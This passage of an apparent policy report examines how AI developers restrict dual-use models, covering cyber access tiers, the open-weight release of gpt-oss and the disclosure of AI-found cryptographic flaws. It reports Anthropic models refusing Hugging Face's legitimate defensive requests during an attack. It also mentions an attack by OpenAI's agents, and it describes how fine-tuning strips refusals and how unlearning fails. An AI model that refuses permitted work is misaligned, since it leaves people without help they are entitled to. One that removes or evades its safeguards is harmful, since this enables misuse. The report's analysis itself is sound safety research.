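A security professional and a criminal may type the same request, and a classifier given only the request cannot tell them apart. Verification adds information about who is asking. Anthropic already had a programme that relaxed safeguards on its weaker models for approved users, and on 6 October it extended the programme to its Mythos models and divided it into three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

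| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Writing exploits, simulating attacks with the owner's permission | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

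Members of Project Glasswing moved to the Specialized tier. Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic requires more proof for higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. For Specialized Access, an organisation has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and explain what it cannot do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

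Almost all of this evidence concerns identity and skill. None of it proves good intentions, and organisations vouch for their own security controls, so Anthropic also monitors what people do after it approves them. It requires most members to let it retain records of their use, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations. Companies that handle confidential material dislike having these records kept. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that in September Anthropic introduced a system for monitoring business use without storing the customer's data itself.

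### OpenAI's restricted releases

A week after Project Glasswing started, OpenAI said it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued for objective criteria and increasingly automated identity checks, because it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But only users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work, and OpenAI first gave it to a limited number of vetted companies, organisations and researchers.

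OpenAI and Anthropic restricted different things, so their decisions are only partly comparable. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.4 to the public and restricted the Cyber version, which mainly removed refusals. Anthropic gave the public no access to the model underlying Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed by May, using the example of a request for a working exploit for a flaw that is already public. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses, but it writes the exploit for a verified defender. If the defender then asks it to run the exploit against a live system, it refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber will do so. OpenAI expected the Cyber version to be more permissive but not much more capable.

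OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's original approach with GPT-6 Astra. It released the model broadly on 3 September, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections, but kept the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI would not name them. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme once it was confident that the model helped defence without making misuse too easy. In April, OpenAI had objected to deciding centrally who gets access, but by September it was choosing testers in private. A month later, Anthropic published criteria under which anyone could apply.

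OpenAI also used information about users to tighten access. Astra refuses more kinds of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. This can catch some people whom identity checks would miss, although a researcher with unusual but legitimate interests might look risky too.

Dual-use concerns extend to biological research, and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind was among the restricted models that CSET named. Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version of Fable 5 with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still in place. Vetting can let useful research continue in both biology and cybersecurity, but the argument for a head start is much weaker in biology. Protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer than the two weeks a software patch might take, so a developer that restricts a biology model for three months and then releases it may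 achieve very little.

### How long should a head start last?

Neither company published a rule for deciding this. The economist Joshua Gans offers one way to think about it in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gans imagines a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. Policy sets the defensive window, during which the bank can prepare before an attack begins, and the bank's liability for the harm from a breach.

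The window gives the bank time to remove flaws, and liability affects how hard it works in that time. Partial liability can be better than full liability, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its software quickly has a reason to hurry. The bank may then spend more on extra defence than that defence saves in expected harm. A longer window strengthens the case for higher liability, because the bank does more of its work while the attacker is shut out, and full liability is best if the window is long enough. These results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small.

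Delay has its own downside, since everyone else has to wait for the model. The more valuable broad access is, the stronger the case for a short delay and weaker liability. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately, depending on how large these downsides are.

A small calculation shows how the answer can change. The numbers are illustrative and not from Gans, and the calculation leaves out liability and the attacker's hurry. Suppose a model will be useful for 12 months before something better replaces it, and releasing it today would cause an expected $100 million of harm. Each month that only defenders have access halves that figure.

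| Head start | Expected harm | Net benefit if public use is worth $10 million a month | Net benefit if it is worth $60 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $20 million | $620 million |
| 1 month | $50 million | $60 million | $610 million |
| 2 months | $25 million | $75 million | $575 million |
| 3 months | $12.5 million | $77.5 million | $527.5 million |
| 4 months | $6.25 million | $73.75 million | $473.75 million |

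If public use of the model is worth $10 million a month, a three-month delay before release is best, while at $60 million a month the developer should release it immediately. Withholding the model is best if defenders cannot use the delay and public use is worth little. For example, if nobody can repair the flaws and public use is worth only $5 million a month, releasing the model causes $100 million of harm for at most $60 million of benefit.

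The result depends heavily on how fast defenders can reduce the harm, and the Glasswing figures are least encouraging on this point. A developer could use its patching records to estimate this speed and adjust the exclusive period. In its announcements, Anthropic instead tied general release to the quality of its safeguards and set no target for the share of flaws repaired. Gans also finds that staged access becomes the best policy in more situations when AI makes both sides better at searching. The exclusive period need not be longer, though, so a more capable model is not in itself a reason to extend it.

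### Favouritism, leaks and motives

When many organisations want a model for cyber defence, its developer has to decide which of them should get access, and this quickly became a source of complaint. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and argued that access to models had become a competitive advantage in the security industry.

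The objection applies more to some partners than others. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation maintain software that much of the world runs, and the public benefits when they fix it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access also gives them an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic expected partners to share information with one another "to the extent they’re able", which does little to help companies outside the group.

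Independent researchers had to wait longer. Willison, who was not a partner, thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off because the security risks were credible. Individuals have been able to apply for Defense Access since October, but researchers who develop exploits still need an organisation to apply for the higher tier.

Poorer countries are in a similar position. All eleven launch partners were American, and the members added in June came from only a small fraction of the world's countries. People everywhere benefit from patches to widely used software, but a program written for one country's tax office or hospitals may have no partner looking after it. The US government also helps review Specialized applications, which gives it influence over who may test other countries' critical systems, even though it has its own reasons to leave some flaws unpatched.

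The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* objects to delay more generally, because the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the best tools, the longer they are exposed to attackers who will keep working regardless. This is a good argument for giving defenders access quickly, but a weaker one for immediate public release, which would give the same tools to attackers who do not yet have them.

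Hugging Face's experience in July shows how exclusion can hinder an organisation under attack. While dealing with the attack by OpenAI's agents, it asked Anthropic's models for help, and Forlini reports that they refused because they were too cautious. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. Even a two-day review would have been slow during an attack, so organisations need to get verified before an emergency.

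People who were never vetted can also get access. On the day Mythos Preview launched, a group on a private Discord channel got in through one of Anthropic's outside suppliers, according to City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry*. The later limits on user numbers, devices and login keys make stolen or shared accounts less likely, but they cannot stop every dishonest employee or careless supplier. Leaked access is much less serious than leaked weights, because the developer can close the account. Developers should still allow for the possibility that attackers may have access during the defensive window.

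Some critics doubt that safety was the main reason for the restrictions. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* argued that the model was very expensive to run, that Anthropic seemed to lack the resources for a general release, and that hinting at dangerous capabilities was a good way to raise the company's valuation. The point about cost has some support. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much to use as its successors, and in June Anthropic was still so unsure of its computing capacity that it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks.

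Anthropic later released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model at the same price, but sold one to everybody and restricted the other. A shortage of computers cannot explain that decision. The most obvious difference between the two is the risk of misuse. This does not settle what the company was thinking in April, when safety and the shortage were both reasons for a small release.

Commercial interest is harder to dismiss, partly because it can favour either tighter or looser restrictions. Restricted programmes are also products, and OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. But once customers complained about refusals, loosening the safeguards became the more profitable choice. In September, with both companies preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and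 that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Better classifiers could achieve that without letting more dangerous requests through. Outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests got past the old and new versions, as well as how many harmless ones are no longer stopped, to tell whether they did.

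## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use or withdraw access, both of which vetting depends on, and it cannot make anyone install a correction. Publishing calls for more certainty than waiting does, because the developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot reverse an open-weight release.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.ai note in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once one skilled team has done this and posted the altered model, anyone can download it. People sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident too, because further training on ordinary data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

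Many of the benefits also depend on having the weights. Some safety research involves looking inside a model to see how it arrives at an answer, which an API doesn't allow. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. Speakers of a language that large developers neglect can train the model further on their own texts. Open models give customers an alternative when a company raises its prices or its model refuses to help, as Hugging Face found during the attack in July.

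The value of these benefits is harder to estimate. *Beyond the binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models, so it extrapolates from open-source software. The benefit to poorer countries is also easy to overstate. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the rector of the United Nations University points out that an open licence doesn't help people who lack the data, computing power and expertise to use the model.

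### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open language models since GPT-2. It had already postponed the release once, citing safety.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, then tested it. They call this method malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests, but the researchers thought this was the wrong test because a determined attacker would retrain the model first.

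They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version in biology, using a web browser and exercises in spotting errors in laboratory procedures, and another in hacking.

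In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asks whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" level of its safety framework, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also asks whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The researchers compared the model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below High, and with three open models from China.

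| Biology test | What the model has to do | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions on practical know-how that is hard to find | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
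| TroubleshootingBench | Work out why an unpublished procedure failed | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Answer questions on pathogens and laboratory work | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The hacking version of gpt-oss improved very little. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model failed unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the hacking version would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in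 private, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the worst-case model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that releasing the weights might add a small amount of biological capability, and OpenAI released them.

### What the test could not show

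The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss before comparing them. This probably made gpt-oss's lead look larger than it was, so any error was on the cautious side.

The estimate of the worst case is less certain. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, none of it involving real, previously unknown software flaws, and they gave the model only simple tools. They also didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers might do better on any of these points. They can also keep trying for years, using methods that nobody had in August 2025, so the most that OpenAI could get out of the model at the time isn't a permanent limit.

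METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI counted nine of the recommendations as adopted, but METR's figures add up to eight, including only two of the six extra tests and comparisons it proposed. The review also left out some plausible routes to harm, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

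METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI never said what score would have counted as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain its reasoning. The thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests. The judgement that o3 was below High therefore seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, where the worst-case gpt-oss also fell short of the experts. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI applied its own standard properly, although they can examine how it built its worst-case model.

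Even so, the study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, and it supports the claim that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on that claim alone, because a series of releases could each add little and still reach a dangerous level together. Ten releases that each made open models 5% more capable would make them 63% more capable in total.

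### Do safeguards survive in published weights?

A company that hosts a model can put classifiers around it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But anyone who runs the weights can leave the classifiers out, so an open model's protection has to be in the weights.

Training a model to refuse gives little protection, since a small amount of further training can undo it. Some developers have tried "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model but often only hides it. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite a study in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. They also warn that the usual tests can make such defences look more durable than they are.

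The best results so far come from removing hazardous material from the training data. In several studies from 2025, models trained without this material resisted hostile retraining far better than models patched afterwards, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the relevant documents or lets it search for them. Researchers also don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so it is hard to decide what to remove.

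OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks less encouraging. The company had cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such cut. The two findings are compatible, because halving the amount of biology text is very different from removing the hazardous part. A model can apparently learn a subject nearly as well from half the material, which suggests that filtering has to be thorough to work.

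Researchers are also trying to train models so that a dangerous ability sits in a separate part, which the developer can leave out of the release. So far they have shown this only at small scale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists tamper-resistant training as an unsolved problem. For now, a developer should assume that a capable attacker will be able to use every ability in the released model.

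### The arguments for and against

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued against unrestricted release of the most capable models. It said that some models likely to appear soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing them, and that developers could achieve many of the same aims in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access.

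The limits of testing have strengthened the argument against publishing weights. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's parliament that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. If Anthropic misjudged that risk, it can still add safeguards, which it could not do if it had published the weights.

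Kapoor and colleagues make the best case for publishing. They trace the benefits and the risks to the same properties, such as the freedom to adapt a model and run it locally, so a developer who restricts access to remove the risks also loses some of the benefits. Controlled access might be enough for a visiting researcher, but not for a hospital that cannot send its data elsewhere. They also found that most studies of misuse had not shown that open models add to the risk from existing tools. Withholding the weights also leaves a few companies to decide who may use the technology, which is a harm even if none of them abuses that power.

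CFG replies that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify withholding almost anything, so deciding whether to publish a model's weights also requires some evidence about what that model can do.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they were mostly discussing different models. Kapoor and colleagues assessed the evidence on models available by early 2024, while Seger and colleagues were worried about more capable ones to come. The case for publishing a model is strong if even a version deliberately modified to be more dangerous falls well short of dangerous ability. If that version reaches the threshold, the developer has no reliable safeguard to fall back on and should not publish the weights. The hardest decisions concern models whose test results are too close to that threshold to be conclusive. Publication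 is permanent, which favours waiting in those cases.

### Release procedures proposed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, CFG proposed a tiered system in which developers may open a model only as far as they have shown to be safe. They could show this with a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. CFG wanted government institutes to lead in setting the thresholds because developers were applying very different standards. That year, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Around the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests, though CFG acknowledged that those tests do not measure the dangers Anthropic warned about.

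Concordia AI and Z.ai published a more detailed procedure in November 2026. Under it, a developer tests the worst version of the model that a well-resourced attacker could make. The developer also considers how people will use the model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope, then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Developer's judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if users remove the safeguards | Publish the weights |
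| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, admit vetted users, or offer a hosted version first |
| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance for its field | Suspend the release |

One recommendation is to set the danger thresholds lower for open models than for hosted ones, because the developer cannot intervene once the weights are published. This fits the evidence on safeguards. Under such thresholds, a model could be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish.

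Z.ai followed a procedure of this kind with its GLM-5.3 model in August. Security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It could have stopped at any earlier stage without releasing any weights, whereas OpenAI released GPT-2 weights at every stage. The yellow zone also allows gated downloads, in which only approved users receive the file. This helps to identify the first users but cannot prevent the model from spreading beyond them.

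The procedure has two weak points. First, it asks for only light checks on models well below the frontier. This makes sense while the frontier is fairly safe, but once the best closed models can attack well-protected systems, a model some way behind them could still be dangerous. Second, it leaves out loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside human control, because Concordia AI and Z.ai found no substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely. They may be right about the likelihood, but open release makes recovery harder. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could deactivate the unreleased model involved, which would have been impossible if thousands of people had held copies.

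### How far behind are open models?

Zhang reports Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the newer estimate also holds for hacking, open models would match Claude Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. This is only a rough guide, since the gap varies by skill, but it fits Anthropic's own forecasts.

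The strongest open models are Chinese, and Western developers are trying to catch up. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

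Keeping weights private doesn't fully protect a capability, because others can train a new model on the private model's answers, a practice called distillation. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models in this way.

### What governments allow

The United States has mostly favoured open models. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the government's voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open ones. According to unnamed sources in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, although the government could later ask to review an open model whose abilities jump. Conner pointed out in *The Many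 Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that the government had still not published the rules by mid-October.

The exemption spares open-weight releases from review even though nobody can undo them, which is the reverse of what Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend. One reason for it is that a review could slow American developers who are competing with cheap Chinese models. Open models also add less risk while they are well behind closed ones, so the exemption becomes harder to defend as the gap closes.

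American policy towards Chinese open models is less settled. The House committee found that businesses across the economy already use them, often in ways that are hard to track, and called for a competitive American alternative. Its chairmen compared the models' spread to that of Huawei equipment, which cost billions of dollars to remove from American networks. But by mid-October the government had not added Chinese developers to its trade blacklist over the alleged distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of limits on government purchases, defences against distillation and support for American rivals. A ban on exports or imports would come too late for models that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still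 work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

The European Union excuses developers of free, open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of those riskier models have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, as they would if the models were closed. A company that substantially changes an open model can become subject to a developer's duties. The testing duties suit open models because they apply before anyone has a copy. Incident reporting is less dependable, since the original developer may never hear about an incident.

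China's government encourages open release while keeping the means to limit it. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a public speech, but Webster cautions in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi gave equal weight to security and control in it.

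On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in large models and agents. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before they transfer listed technology abroad or license it for use there. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television that said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. If they needed to register, the exemption probably covers only models that are already public, not future ones.

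The proposed Chinese controls would cover the transfer of weights, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through an API or an app. The American review, by contrast, covers hosted models but not open weights. The Chinese registration mainly collects information on who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price, and does not check safety.

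## Deciding which discoveries to publish

A developer cannot take back a published discovery, just as it cannot take back published weights, but it has more ways to release a discovery partially or gradually. It can announce a flaw without explaining it, explain it only to the people who can repair it, or publish everything later. Developers faced this choice over a new kind of discovery in 2026, when AI models began finding weaknesses in the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and most other internet traffic.

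| Choice | What outsiders learn | When it fits | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The result and the method, at once | Nobody yet relies on the thing that has the flaw | Attackers learn the method on the same day as defenders |
| Delay | Everything, after a set date or event | Someone can use the time to check or repair | The news leaks, or the date keeps moving |
| Partial publication | The conclusion without the method | People need to act before the details are safe to share | Outsiders cannot check the claim, and rumours spread |
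| Access on application | A public account, with details for vetted researchers | Other researchers need dangerous data for their own work | The gatekeeper admits the wrong person or rejects the right one |
| Silence | Nothing | Even a hint would help attackers, and nobody could act on a warning | Someone else finds the flaw while defenders are unprepared |

### When does publishing help attackers more?

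In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The danger can come from detailed data, such as the design of a weapon. It can also come from an idea alone, which tells a capable person what to try, or from drawing attention to something already public. A developer that withholds its data but publishes its conclusion therefore still shows attackers that the same search is worth their time.

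*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, asks when publication helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing adds little risk if attackers would get the knowledge anyway or could not use it. It helps defenders if enough of them will work on a remedy, there is a good remedy to find, and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned that many harms from AI do not.

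### Why nobody can patch mathematics

A cryptographic algorithm is a mathematical recipe for scrambling data or proving who sent it, and programmers sometimes make mistakes when they turn it into code. Soghoian (2026) recalls in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that in 2014 a mistake in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption library, let attackers read keys and passwords from servers' memory. Correcting the code fixes that kind of flaw.

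If an encryption algorithm is weak, every program that follows it correctly is weak too. Sometimes a longer key restores the protection. Otherwise people have to replace the algorithm at both ends of every connection, and some equipment cannot take a new one. Replacing the algorithm also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes, warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later (notice quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

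The world had already started one such replacement. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods behind most of today's web encryption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has therefore approved "post-quantum" algorithms designed to resist attacks by such a computer. Switching to them is slow. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a presidential order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

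### Deadlines, expert review and hashes

Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw usually comes with a deadline, often 90 days, to encourage the maintainer to patch it promptly. A widely used algorithm has no single maintainer and takes years to replace, so publishing an attack on it after 90 days would leave nearly all its users exposed. A developer can still set a date to reconsider a decision not to publish, as the Partnership on AI suggested.

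A developer can also show the work to outside experts first. They may find mistakes, estimate how much computing an attack would need, and give the public an independent opinion. But each extra reader might leak the work, the developer usually picks the readers, and experts who have promised secrecy cannot correct a false rumour.

A developer can use a cryptographic hash to prove later what it knew at an earlier date. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its string or find another file with the same string. The developer writes up a flaw and posts only the string. When it later publishes the file, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the developer had that exact document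 when it posted the string.

Before hashing the file, the developer should add a long random passage to it. Otherwise an outsider could guess a short message, such as the name of a broken algorithm, and confirm the guess by comparing its hash with the published one. The developer should also post the hash somewhere that it cannot edit afterwards. Even then, the hash does not show whether the document is correct. A dishonest developer could also post hashes of several contradictory documents and reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

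### July: HAWK and a shortened AES

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, the model the company had restricted under Project Glasswing. One attack targets HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing messages that had survived two years of expert review. The model found this attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the work needed to recover a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which removes much of its appeal.

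The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for data shared between people who hold the same key. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer. The model sped up the best attack of its type on a 7-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still can't be used in practice, because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing.

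Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies. It then published both papers in full and simultaneously announced the HAWK result on NIST's public mailing list. Openness was easy to justify in this case because nobody used HAWK yet and NIST had invited people to attack it.

Checking the results was harder. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is too large to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that an idea the model had found in a week was correct. Anthropic also held back the details of a practical attack on a shortened version of another cipher, LEA, until it understood the result better. This delay had nothing to do with danger. Developers should explain why they are delaying publication, because outsiders may otherwise assume that the result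 is dangerous.

Anthropic ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that immediately affected systems in use, and said that universities, governments and industry would all have to help answer. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that companies and the Trump administration had been privately discussing actual findings of this kind since the summer.

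### November: the lattice papers

Anthropic's next results concerned two NIST standards that people already use, the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company, usually in combination with an older algorithm. Unreleased Claude models found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice that both standards use. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November.

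Rumours spread over the next two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA. The story continued anyway. *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted that a "few people" had told him an AI lab could break RSA-2048, a widely used version.

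Anthropic had twice postponed publication during this period, according to Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. His account should be treated as unconfirmed because it comes from *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) on Basis Desk, which uses AI to write its articles.

Anthropic published four papers late on Monday 30 November. One described the attack, and the other three strengthened the case for lattice cryptography, particularly a slower kind that uses "unstructured" lattices. The company included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so anyone can verify them.

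The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) gave its opinion the same day. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes it as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that breaking even the weakest version of the standards this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far from feasible.

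These standards build their lattices from blocks of a fixed size and add more blocks for more security. The attack matters because, if designers enlarged the blocks instead, security against a quantum computer would rise much more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack, but did not know whether they could ever reduce the computation it needs against the current standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum algorithms, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old ones.

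CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort each attempt took. These reports would be valuable because an algorithm that has survived a long and expensive attack deserves more confidence than one nobody has tried to break. Companies have little reason to publicise such failures unless someone asks.

The two-week delay improved the publication, because an independent estimate of the danger was available on the first day, but it also allowed rumours to spread. A short notice saying that the papers concerned lattices and not RSA would have prevented much of the alarm. But Anthropic may have had a reason for keeping quiet. It had apparently already told the government about weaknesses in other algorithms, and if a company denies every false rumour, people can infer that a rumour it doesn't deny is true.

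Anthropic also gained from the excitement. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday. Nothing suggests that Anthropic encouraged the rumours, but a developer can evidently profit when people overestimate what its models have broken.

### December: four warnings

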